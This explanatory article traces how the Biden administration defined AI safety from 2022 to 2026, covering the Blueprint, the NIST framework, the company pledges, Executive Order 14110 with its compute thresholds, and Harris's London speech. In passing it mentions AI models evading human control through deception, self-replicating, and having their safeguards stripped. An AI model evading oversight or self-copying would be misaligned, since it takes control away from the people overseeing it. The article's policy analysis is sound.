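# The Biden administration's full-spectrum definition of AI safety, 2023 to 2026

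## What "AI safety" meant in Washington before October 2023

In late 2023 the administration of US President Joe Biden adopted a broad definition of AI safety that covered discrimination, loss of privacy, fraud and disinformation as well as catastrophic risks, such as weapons built with AI help or systems that escape human control. Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, assigned federal agencies work on both kinds of problem. Two days later, in a speech in London, Vice President Kamala Harris argued for addressing the "full spectrum" of AI risk. According to the White House fact sheet for her trip, reproduced by the American Presidency Project as *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), the administration was also setting up a US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The full-spectrum definition was federal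 policy only briefly. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and in June 2025 his Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety".

The definition joined two bodies of work, done mostly by different people with different worries. Washington had dealt with both before October 2023, and in the documents it produced, "safety" was usually one concern among several.

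### Two bodies of work

One camp of researchers and campaigners studied present harms from fairly ordinary software, such as programs that sort job applicants, score borrowers or help police decide where to look. A program that learns from past decisions picks up the patterns in them, including the prejudiced ones, and applies them to everyone it handles, even if nobody intends it to. The Conversation's *The White House's AI Bill of Rights outlines five principles* gives the example of the Los Angeles Police Department, which used AI products that reinforced racially biased policies already in place. Most of the evidence in this field was similar, documenting things that had happened to identifiable people.

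The other camp worried about frontier risk, meaning possible large-scale harm from the most capable AI models. The harm could come from misuse, if a model gave someone the knowledge they lacked to make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. It could also come from loss of control, if a system pursued goals its makers did not intend and they could no longer stop it. In 2023 the case for taking these risks seriously relied largely on arguments and forecasts, because such systems did not yet exist.

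Its best-known document is a one-sentence statement, published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, put the number of signatories at more than 350. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta signed.

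The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they wrote in a preamble that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and they hoped a short text would open up discussion. As a result, the sentence contains no mechanism, date or policy. Its weight comes almost entirely from its signatories, several of whom ran the companies building the technology, and this drew scepticism. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) discussed the statement alongside a March 2023 letter in which Elon Musk and many others had sought a pause in AI development, and the paper's editors added a question to the headline asking whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

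The two camps disagreed about how much government staff, money and presidential time each problem should get, but neither denied that the other's problem existed. In the press release, the Center for AI Safety called it crucial to address the negative effects of AI that people around the world were already feeling. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington, told Harris in July 2023 that talk of the long-term risks of highly capable models might distract officials from what AI was already doing to Americans. In the same remarks, published as *CDT CEO Joins Vice President Harris Roundtable on AI* (2023), she asked for continued momentum on consumer harms "even as you address other AI issues too".

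The vocabulary also differed. The people worried about extinction had "AI safety" in the name of their organisation. Givens spoke of harms, rights and discrimination. When she asked for checks on the AI tools that agencies buy, she listed "safety, efficacy, discrimination, or privacy harms" as separate items.

### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The administration's first general statement on AI came from the present-harms side. In October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science, published the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. The office had spent a year gathering views through panels, listening sessions and a formal request for information, as it explained in the White House's *What is the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights?*. It addressed five principles to the reader as "you":

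- **Safe and effective systems.** Developers should test a system before release and monitor it afterwards, and should be prepared to withdraw it or never deploy it at all.
- **Algorithmic discrimination protections.** Automated systems should not contribute to unjustified worse treatment of people because of race, sex, religion, age, disability or another characteristic that the law protects. Designers should check for disparities before and after release.
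- **Data privacy.** Companies should collect only the data they strictly need. Employers, schools and landlords should not watch people continuously where this is likely to limit their rights or opportunities.
- **Notice and explanation.** People should know when an automated system is in use, and how and why it reached a result that affects them.
- **Human alternatives, consideration and fallback.** People should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a human being who can put a mistake right.

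Safety is one of the five principles, and it means roughly what it means for a car or a drug, that the product works as intended and does not endanger its user or people nearby. Discrimination and privacy are separate principles. None of the five covers weapons, self-copying models or loss of control.

The principles apply to automated systems that could meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources and services, such as housing, credit, healthcare or government benefits. They cover even a simple formula that wrongly cuts off someone's benefits because, as the White House noted, less sophisticated tools can cause the same harms as advanced ones.

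The White House's *About this Document* describes the Blueprint as a white paper that is "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy". It creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, and the White House acknowledged that the principles might not suit some law enforcement and national security work. Any legal force behind them came from older laws against discrimination and unfair dealing. MeriTalk's *White House Issues Blueprint for AI Bill of Rights* reports an official's claim that more than a dozen agencies were acting alongside the release, for instance against employers with discriminatory hiring algorithms and against automated systems that reinforce housing segregation.

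### NIST and the AI Risk Management Framework

Less than four months later NIST, the national measurement laboratory, produced a document with a wider reach. Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and it now belongs to the Commerce Department. Its staff work on atomic clocks, reference materials and technical standards. NIST describes itself as a non-regulatory agency whose mission is to promote American innovation and competitiveness through measurement science. IEEE's *NIST*, an explainer from the engineers' professional association, states that the agency does not regulate industries or make its standards compulsory. It can tell a company how to test a system but cannot fine the company for skipping the test. NIST guidance becomes an obligation only when a body with other powers, such as Congress, a regulator or a government buyer, writes it into a rule or a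 contract.

The *AI Risk Management Framework* is guidance of this sort. Congress asked for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST released it on 26 January 2023 (AGORA, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, 2023). *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (NIST, 2023) describes the framework as voluntary and meant for organisations of any size in any sector. It defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad the consequences would be. It sorts the work of managing risk into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI.

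| Characteristic | What it requires of a system |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | It does the intended job accurately and keeps doing it |
| Safe | Under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment |
| Secure and resilient | It withstands attacks and unexpected events, or fails gracefully |
| Accountable and transparent | People who deal with it can get information about it and its outputs |
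| Explainable and interpretable | Users can learn how it reached an output and what the output means |
| Privacy-enhanced | Its design reflects values such as anonymity, confidentiality and control over one's data |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Its makers deal with harmful bias and discrimination |

"Safe" has a narrow meaning in this list. NIST took the definition from an international technical standard, gave top priority to risks of serious injury or death, and pointed to transport and healthcare as models. It recommended simulation, real-time monitoring and the ability to shut a system down.

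NIST analyzed fairness separately. Its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the web version of this chapter, now marked as under revision, distinguishes three sources of bias. Systemic bias is found in institutions and their data, computational and statistical bias often comes from unrepresentative samples, and human-cognitive bias arises in how people interpret a system's output. All three can occur without any prejudice. Removing bias does not guarantee fairness, since a tool might give balanced predictions across demographic groups and still be unusable for people with disabilities.

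In NIST's vocabulary, a hiring program that never physically hurt anyone could be safe but unfair. NIST called a system "trustworthy" if it had all the qualities on its list, including safety and fairness. The administration changed how the federal government talked when it began using "safety" as the name for the whole list in autumn 2023.

The change was smaller in substance. NIST had already covered both kinds of danger in January 2023, under another name. It said that an organisation should safely stop building and using a system that was already doing serious harm or that threatened a catastrophe, and should not resume until it could manage the risk. The instruction is weaker than it sounds, because NIST declined to prescribe how much risk is tolerable and let each organisation decide, within the laws and norms that applied to it.

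### The meetings and the company commitments

By then ChatGPT had made AI a matter for the president. On 4 May 2023 Harris met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, and Biden dropped in. The White House (2023) reported that Harris and Biden had pressed the companies to reduce "both the current and potential risks" of AI, and listed risks to safety, security, human and civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values. Officials cited the Blueprint and the NIST framework together as the standard for responsible conduct. The administration was clearly handling the two sets of concerns as one agenda, but safety was still only one of the listed risks. In *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*, Harris (2023) likewise puts threats to "safety and security" first and adds the infringement of civil rights and privacy as a further problem.

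The White House then heard from the other camp. Union leaders came on 30 June to talk about jobs, health, privacy and civil rights at work. On 12 July Harris met ten leaders of consumer, labour and civil rights organisations, including the trade union federation AFL-CIO, the older people's lobby AARP and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. The White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023) lists some of the harms they described: fraudsters using AI to target older people, a biased algorithm that had cost women job interviews, and automated trackers that were pushing warehouse workers to skip breaks and move dangerously fast. Harris said that choosing between innovation and protecting people was a "false choice". Givens asked for specific measures, including a government-wide policy on agencies' own use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which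 sets such rules for agencies, was already drafting one.

Nine days after that meeting, on 21 July, seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight pledges under three headings. Under "safety" the companies promised to share information about risks and to carry out red-teaming, structured testing in which people try to make a system fail or misbehave. Under "security" they promised to guard unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. Under "trust" they promised ways to mark AI-generated images and sound, public reports on what their models can and cannot do, research on bias and privacy, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

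The red-teaming pledge names the risks that testers must look for:

- help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons;
- help with finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems;
- what a model can do when connected to tools, including control of physical equipment;
- the capacity of a model to copy itself;
- "societal risks, such as bias and discrimination".

Four of the five are frontier risks. The last is a present harm, and listing it under safety is closer to the October definition than anything in the NIST list. Readers could easily miss it. *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, from the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the extinction statement, summarised the tests as "bio, cyber, self-replication, and so on", without naming the present harm.

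The scope clause matters more than the list of pledges. Where the pledges mention particular models, they cover only generative models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The Blueprint had instead defined its scope by a system's effects on people. It would have covered the interview-screening algorithm that Harris had heard about on 12 July, but no one had promised to red-team that algorithm.

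The commitments also had a gap on frontier models. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, published by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), pointed out that the companies had not said how test results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could find a serious problem, disclose its testing procedure and launch anyway without clearly breaking its commitments.

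Eight more companies joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Under their version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), testers were to consider the same risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", presumably because not all of these firms were building general-purpose frontier models. In its announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House called the pledges a bridge to government action and confirmed that it was preparing an executive order and that OMB's draft rules would follow soon.

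In late October the White House announced that Harris would give a policy speech in London and then attend a British-hosted summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It said she would keep pressing for human, civil, labour and consumer rights, and for privacy, and would make clear that the administration wanted a future in which "every person is safe from the harms of AI".

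## Executive Order 14110 and how it divided AI risks among agencies

In the opening paragraph of Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden warned that irresponsible use of AI could worsen fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, push people out of work, stifle competition and endanger national security. He assigned different risks to different departments and put far more legal power behind some assignments than others.

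### How the White House wrote the order

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can impose duties on private companies only where a law passed by Congress grants that power. The Biden administration relied on executive powers because Congress could not agree on legislation, according to *The Biden Administration’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS.

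The fullest account of the drafting is an Associated Press story that Fortune (2023) carried on the morning of the signing. Much of it comes from Biden's aides, so it is favorable to him. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, recalled Biden telling his staff that they could not move at a normal government pace. Biden thought Washington had been late to deal with the risks of social media. In the months before the drafting, his science advisers devoted two meetings to AI, and his cabinet discussed it at two more. On Thursday 26 October, he went through the final version with aides in the Oval Office, in a meeting that was scheduled for 30 minutes and ran for 70.

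Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who oversaw national AI policy, told reporters what had caught the president's attention, according to Tech Policy Press' *Bruce Reed*. Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and knew that software could clone a voice from three seconds of sound. He worried about older people losing money to a caller who sounded like a relative. One weekend at Camp David, he had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Reed, who watched it with him, said Biden "saw plenty more to worry about".

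Labour and civil rights groups put significant pressure on the White House to address harms that AI was already causing, and the American Civil Liberties Union was among those that met officials. In *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*, Landers and Barr (2023) reported for ABC News that, according to aides, former President Barack Obama had also helped with the draft. The Associated Press reporters did not name the officials who wrote the individual sections, so it is hard to tell whether the split between kinds of risk was deliberate or arose because different offices each wrote up what they knew.

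### Eight principles and their sections

Section 2 contains eight principles for agencies to follow:

1. AI must be safe and secure.
2. The country should promote responsible innovation, competition and collaboration.
3. AI development should support American workers.
4. AI policy must advance equity and civil rights.
5. The government must protect consumers.
6. It must protect privacy and civil liberties.
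7. It must manage the risks of its own use of AI.
8. It should lead abroad.

Each principle has an operative section of its own, in the same order, from section 4 on safety and security to section 11 on international work. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, went through them for the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress. (Laurie Harris, one of the two analysts, is not the vice president.) They counted the tasks that had a definite product, most of which also had a deadline. Their figures for the seven domestic sections are these:

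| Section | Subject | Agencies with leading tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Safety and security | Commerce, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense | 27 |
| 5 | Innovation and competition | State, Homeland Security, National Science Foundation, Energy | 21 |
| 6 | Workers | Labor, Council of Economic Advisers | 4 |
| 7 | Equity and civil rights | Justice, Health and Human Services, Agriculture, Labor, Housing | 9 |
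| 8 | Consumers, patients, passengers and students | Health and Human Services, Transportation, Education | 9 |
| 9 | Privacy | OMB, NIST, National Science Foundation | 6 |
| 10 | The government's own use of AI | OMB and most large agencies | 29 |

Biden's order assigned 24 tasks on present harms in sections 7, 8 and 9, nearly as many as the 27 in section 4. Totals for the whole order vary with what one counts as a task. *By the Numbers* (2023), from the Stanford University research institute HAI, counts 150 requirements, while GAO (2025), Congress's audit office, reported more than 100.

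An official told reporters before the signing that the safety and security items had the earliest deadlines, which was roughly right. Commerce had 90 days to start collecting reports from AI developers, while Labor had a year to write guidance on hiring by federal contractors. But the shortest deadlines, 30 days, were for the Transportation Department to instruct one of its councils and for a board that funds upgrades to government computers.

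Section 4 contains nearly all the work on frontier risk. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for testing powerful models. The Energy Department had the same deadline to plan tools for checking whether a model's outputs could help with nuclear, chemical or biological threats. Homeland Security had to study how people might misuse AI to make such weapons. The White House science office had to design a screening framework for companies that make DNA to order, and agencies that fund life sciences research then had to make its use a condition of funding.

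Under the order, the Department of Homeland Security would incorporate NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework into safety guidelines for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. The White House would then coordinate steps to make all or part of those guidelines mandatory.

Section 7, on civil rights, gave the Attorney General 90 days to convene the heads of the federal civil rights offices and a year to report on AI in criminal justice, including bail, sentencing, police surveillance and crime forecasting. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former official who helped write the administration's AI principles, told the Associated Press that deciding what to do about law enforcement's use of AI had been one of the government's biggest challenges. The order addressed this through the report, which had to recommend limits on police use but could not impose any. Section 7 also gave the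 health and agriculture departments 180 days to explain how states should use automated systems to distribute public benefits, including how a person could appeal to a human.

The privacy tasks in section 9 are narrower than the principle behind them, and none restricts what a private company may collect about its customers. The section required OMB to examine the personal data that agencies buy from brokers, and the National Science Foundation to fund a research network. It also required NIST to write guidelines on differential privacy, a technique for publishing information about a group while provably limiting what anyone can learn about any one member.

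The White House used "safety" more broadly in its publicity than in the order. The Markup's *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address* (2023) is an annotated copy of the White House fact sheet, which lists protecting Americans from "AI-enabled fraud and deception" under safety and security. The fact sheet proposed to do this by detecting and labelling AI-generated content. Section 4 of the order covers that work but does not use the word "fraud", and consumer fraud falls under section 8. The order mentions disinformation only in its opening paragraph, and the labelling work is the closest it comes to assigning a task on it.

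### The dual-use foundation model and the duty to report

Most of the force in section 4 depends on a term that the drafters defined in section 3, the *dual-use foundation model*. A model has to meet several conditions:

- Its developers trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which the model learns from raw data without people labelling each example.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, or weights.
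- It is useful in a wide range of contexts.
- It performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The drafters gave three examples of the danger they had in mind:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
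- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in a wide range of targets;
- evading human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation".

The worry behind the extinction statement was that AI could evade human control, and five months after the statement's publication the president included this danger in a legal definition. The definition introduces its examples of dangers with "such as", so officials could have recognised others. A biased tenant-screening program would still have fallen outside the definition, because it is not a general-purpose model and, although it harms the tenants it rejects, it poses no serious risk to national security or public health in the sense the drafters meant.

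Safeguards do not exempt a model from the definition. If a company trains its chatbot to refuse questions about nerve agents, the underlying model still counts, provided it has the dangerous knowledge. This makes sense if one expects people to get around refusals. Section 4.6, which covers models whose weights anyone can download, lists the removal of safeguards among the security risks.

For these models Biden used the strongest legal tool in the order. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives presidents certain powers over private industry in the interest of national defence. Relying on it, he directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports, within 90 days and then on an ongoing basis, from companies that were developing potential dual-use foundation models or showed an intent to. They had to tell the government about:

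- their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated threats;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- how the model had performed in red-teaming, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

Government Executive's *Agencies are on track with AI executive order deadlines, White House says* (2024) reported that the White House counted the use of these powers among the actions completed by the 90-day mark.

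What a company had to report therefore depended on how the order defined red-teaming. Section 3 defines *AI red-teaming* as structured testing to find flaws in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and together with the developer. Dedicated teams most often do this with adversarial methods, acting as an attacker would. The definition's examples of flaws are "harmful or discriminatory outputs", unforeseen behaviour, limitations and the risks of misuse, so a test for racial bias is red-teaming just as much as a test for help with bioweapons.

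The reporting rule was narrower. Until NIST issued guidance for companies' tests, which was due within 270 days, a company had to report the results of any tests it had run on four subjects: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. These correspond closely to four of the five risks in the companies' voluntary July commitments. The White House left out the fifth, bias and discrimination, when it made the list compulsory.

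The order only required companies to report. It did not require developers to run tests they had not planned, and it did not allow Commerce to delay a release. Under the order, NIST was to write guidelines that would "enable" developers to carry out red-teaming, although the Associated Press wrote that NIST was to create standards ensuring that AI tools were safe and secure before public release. GovAI had noticed in July that the companies never said what a bad test result would mean for a launch, and the order did not specify this either.

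### The thresholds

A definition based on dangerous abilities is hard to apply to a model that nobody has finished building. Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and keep them up to date, and he supplied interim numbers in the meantime. They count operations, single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication:

- a model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations;
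- a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic code, with more than 10²³ operations;
- a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI, if the machines stand in one data centre and network links of over 100 gigabits per second connect them.

The figures for general models and for clusters are related. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at full capacity, reaches the model threshold in

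10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds,

which is about 11.6 days. No real cluster reaches its theoretical maximum for long. At a third of that speed the same training would take about 35 days. Anyone who owned a reportable cluster could therefore train a reportable model within weeks, and the government would know where the machines were before the model existed. The duty to report a cluster applied to individuals and organisations as well as companies, and covered its location and total computing power. It was possible to avoid it by splitting the machines evenly between two sites, since the rule counted only equipment in a single data centre. A model trained on both halves together would still have needed a report if it passed 10²⁶.

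The biological figure is a thousand times lower, and the same cluster would reach it in under 17 minutes. The order contains no explanation for the gap. Presumably the drafters thought a model trained on genetic sequences could be dangerous at a much smaller size, because its subject is so close to the weapons they feared. A specialised biology model may well lack the broad data, wide range of uses and tens of billions of parameters that the definition requires, but under the interim rule its developer had to report it anyway.

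When the order was signed, no existing model exceeded its general threshold, as far as outsiders could tell. Harris and Jaikaran cite researchers' estimates that no one had yet used 10²⁶ operations to train a model, though OpenAI's GPT-4 fell just below the threshold. The voluntary July commitments had likewise applied only to models more powerful than those already released.

Biden used another statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to cover foreign customers of American cloud companies, which rent out computing power. He gave Commerce 90 days to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report any foreign person using their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Until Commerce set its own test, a model counted if its training required more than 10²⁶ operations and took place on a cluster of the size described above. Commerce also had 180 days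 to propose rules making foreign resellers of American cloud services check their customers' identities. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski 2024), a summary for the legal site Lawfare, begins with the duties of large developers and cloud providers.

No comparable number triggers action on discrimination. The amount of computing behind a hiring program has little to do with how unfairly it treats applicants, and even a simple formula can do harm. A rule on discrimination would need a different trigger, such as the kind of decision a system makes. Biden adopted such a trigger in section 10, but only for systems the government itself uses.

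### "Shall" and "are encouraged"

Biden's choice of verbs shows how much he could demand, and of whom:

| Wording | Who receives it | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| "shall require" | Commerce, acting on companies | Reports on powerful models and large clusters |
| "shall" issue guidance | The housing department | Tenant screening that may break fair housing law |
| "shall" consider actions | The health department | Compliance with nondiscrimination law by health providers |
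| "are encouraged" to consider | Independent regulators | Fraud, discrimination, threats to privacy |

Only the wording in the top row imposes a new duty on private companies. The instructions to the housing and health departments bound Biden's own officials, but mostly required them to produce advice on how existing law applied to AI. A landlord who ignored the housing guidance would have faced no new penalty for doing so, though the Fair Housing Act would still have applied to him.

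The order's weakest wording was for independent regulators, which have some of the most direct power over companies. In section 8(a), Biden encouraged them, "as they deem appropriate", to consider using their powers to protect consumers from fraud, discrimination and threats to privacy, but he set no deadline.

Executive Order 14110 excludes independent regulatory agencies from its definition of "agency." The National Law Review lists the Federal Reserve, the Federal Trade Commission, the Federal Communications Commission, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission among these agencies. Congress set them up to work at some distance from the White House, and Biden did not try to command them. The order therefore encouraged the Federal Communications Commission to act against AI-driven robocalls and the Federal Trade Commission to consider making rules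 on fair competition and consumer protection.

Section 7.3(c), on housing, combines mandatory and voluntary wording in one sentence. The Secretary of Housing and Urban Development "shall" issue guidance on tenant screening and housing advertisements within 180 days, and the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau "is encouraged to" do the same. Only the secretary was required to act, although the subject, harm and deadline were the same for both officials.

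There is a fair defence of this arrangement. Discrimination in housing, lending and hiring was already illegal, and agencies and courts enforced the law. No statute dealt specifically with a general-purpose model that could help someone make a pathogen. Biden could reasonably have decided to use his power where there was the least existing law, and it is hard to see how he could have applied a national defence statute to landlords' software.

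The defence is weaker on information. Commerce could now ask a frontier developer for its test results before anyone was hurt, but nobody gained an equivalent right to see how a hiring program had performed on women or older applicants before employers bought it. A rejected applicant could not rely on the order in court either, because under section 13 it creates no enforceable right against the government or anyone acting for it. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classes the order as applying mainly to the government rather than the private sector. Even on frontier risk, CSIS asked how officials would enforce an order that built on voluntary commitments.

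### Where the two kinds of risk meet

The separation is not complete. Apart from the definition of red-teaming, the drafters put present harms and safety together in a few other places.

Section 4.5, on synthetic content, appears among the order's provisions on weapons and cyberattacks. It gave Commerce 240 days to report on tools for labelling and detecting AI-made images, sound and text, and on ways to stop generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. These harms already occur and have individual victims, and the order places them under safety and security. The section requires only a report and then guidance, and does not oblige any company to label what its models produce.

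NIST's first task under section 4.1 also went beyond frontier risk. NIST had to write a generative AI companion to the AI Risk Management Framework, which already treated fairness and privacy as parts of trustworthiness. The same section required the guidelines for dual-use models to address "safety, security, and trustworthiness" together.

The order most plainly treats discrimination as part of "AI safety" in its section on health care. Section 8(b)(iv) gave the Secretary of Health and Human Services a year to set up an "AI safety program" with Patient Safety Organizations, which collect reports of medical mistakes. The program had to create a common way to identify clinical errors caused by AI, and specifications for a central place to record incidents that harmed patients, caregivers or others, "including through bias or discrimination". If a diagnostic tool missed heart disease more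 often in black patients than in white ones, the program would have counted that as a safety incident. Including discrimination may have been easier in medicine, because a biased diagnosis is also a wrong one and can injure somebody.

Section 10.1(b) joined the two in a binding rule. OMB had 150 days to issue guidance setting minimum practices for any government use of AI affecting people's "rights or safety". The drafters took the suggested practices from the Blueprint and the NIST framework. They include consulting the public, checking data quality, looking for and reducing algorithmic discrimination, telling people when AI is in use, monitoring systems after their introduction, and giving people a human hearing when a decision goes against them. OMB also had to name the uses that agencies should presume to affect rights or safety. The rest of the order has no such trigger based on type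 of use. Because agencies have to follow OMB's rules, these practices were mandatory, unlike those in the Blueprint.

OMB's rule still used "rights" and "safety" as separate terms. It excluded AI in national security systems, which Biden left to a separate memorandum due within 270 days. The same section also gave some encouragement to use the technology by discouraging agencies from banning generative AI outright. The rule did not cover private employers, who could keep using software that a federal agency would have had to check for bias.

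The order gave two institutions work on both sides of the divide. NIST had to write red-teaming guidelines for the most powerful models, develop a method for evaluating differential privacy, and build tools to help agencies follow OMB's minimum practices. The order also created the White House AI Council to coordinate the agencies' work. The deputy chief of staff for policy chaired it, and its 28 other named members included the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the director of the Gender Policy Council.

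Executive Order 14110 does not mention the US AI Safety Institute. It usually assigns NIST's tasks to the Secretary of Commerce, "acting through the Director" of NIST, and does not mention a new body inside the agency. The only new bodies or programmes in the order with "safety" in their names are the health department's programme and the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, a panel of experts to advise Homeland Security on protecting critical infrastructure. The administration announced the institute two days after Biden signed the order, as part of Harris's trip to London.

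## The Vice President's London speech and the case for one definition of safety

### The summit's scope and its critics

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had called the summit for 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park. His officials kept the agenda narrow. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for the public, said the summit would focus on two risks from the most capable general-purpose models. One was misuse, such as using AI to prepare a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control over advanced systems that should follow human intentions.

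The officials noted that AI safety had no universally agreed definition and proposed to define it broadly, as preventing and mitigating harm from AI. The harm could be physical, psychological or economic, and could affect one person or the whole world. This definition covers almost everything Harris was about to raise. The officials still wanted a narrow summit because bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe were already working on other AI risks. They thought these forums and each country's domestic policy should handle bias, misinformation and mass automation. They also wanted a focused discussion among about 100 people.

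According to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, nine of the countries at Bletchley, including China, Kenya and Nigeria, did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI. Britain could therefore offer them a discussion they were not getting elsewhere. But their absence from those groups also weakens the case for dividing the work this way, because they had no seat in most of the forums to which Britain was leaving bias and misinformation.

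On 30 October, the day Biden signed his order, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit a "missed opportunity". Cantwell-Corn (2023) announced the letter in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* for Connected by Data, a British campaign that coordinated it with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AFL-CIO, which had met Harris in July. They objected to the guest list as much as to the subject. They argued that the companies building frontier systems were shaping the rules, while workers fired by an algorithm and borrowers unfairly profiled by one had little say.

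The signatories argued that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", and they did not ask Sunak to ignore frontier risk. Their argument went further than a request for a share of the agenda, because it implied that the two kinds of work have something in common.

Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had complained in July that "frontier model" was an "undefinable moving-target term" that kept existing models out of regulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. On the summit's opening day, Amnesty's Damini Satija pointed out that Sunak had just promoted AI tools to catch benefit fraudsters, as Amnesty International UK's *Sunak's AI Summit should consider possible discriminatory impact of the technology* reports. So the British government was adopting the kind of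 system that worried the letter's signatories.

The summit was somewhat broader than its critics suggested. In *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, the UK government promised discussions of how frontier AI might affect elections, bias, crime and online safety. A UK government discussion paper (2023) listed social harms alongside misuse and loss of control.

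### The argument of the speech

Harris spoke at the US embassy in London on the afternoon of 1 November, the first day of the summit. *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023* (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023) records that she spoke for 15 minutes to about 250 guests. Beforehand, a White House official told reporters that many people in the debate thought governments should concentrate overwhelmingly on catastrophic threats. The official said Harris took those threats seriously but would also use her visit to press for action on bias, discrimination and disinformation. She often asked "existential to whom?" when speaking about AI.

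Harris (2023), in *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, argued in four steps:

1. AI could enable cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and bioweapons that endanger millions of lives. People call these threats existential because they could endanger the existence of humanity, and they demand global action.
2. AI is also causing harm now, and to many people this harm feels existential too.
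3. The present harms therefore demand action as well.
4. So, to define AI safety, "we must consider and address the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable.

Harris supported the second step with four cases. A faulty algorithm removes an older man from his healthcare plan. An abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfake photographs. Biased facial recognition puts an innocent young father in prison. A flood of AI-made falsehoods leaves people unable to tell fact from fiction, which she called existential for democracy.

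The prepared text that Harris's office gave to reporters stated the definition flatly. When she spoke, she added "I offer that", which made it sound more like a proposal to other governments.

Harris's speech on the full spectrum of risk did not mention loss of control, although it was half of the summit's agenda and one of the three example dangers in Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Both of the threats to humanity she described involve people misusing AI.

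### What the order offered in the four cases

Harris presented Executive Order 14110 as part of the answer. The provisions that come closest to her four cases were mostly weak:

| Case | Nearest provision | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Older man loses his health plan | Section 7 guidance on automated systems in public benefits | Advise states, including on appeals to a human; no new duty for a private insurer |
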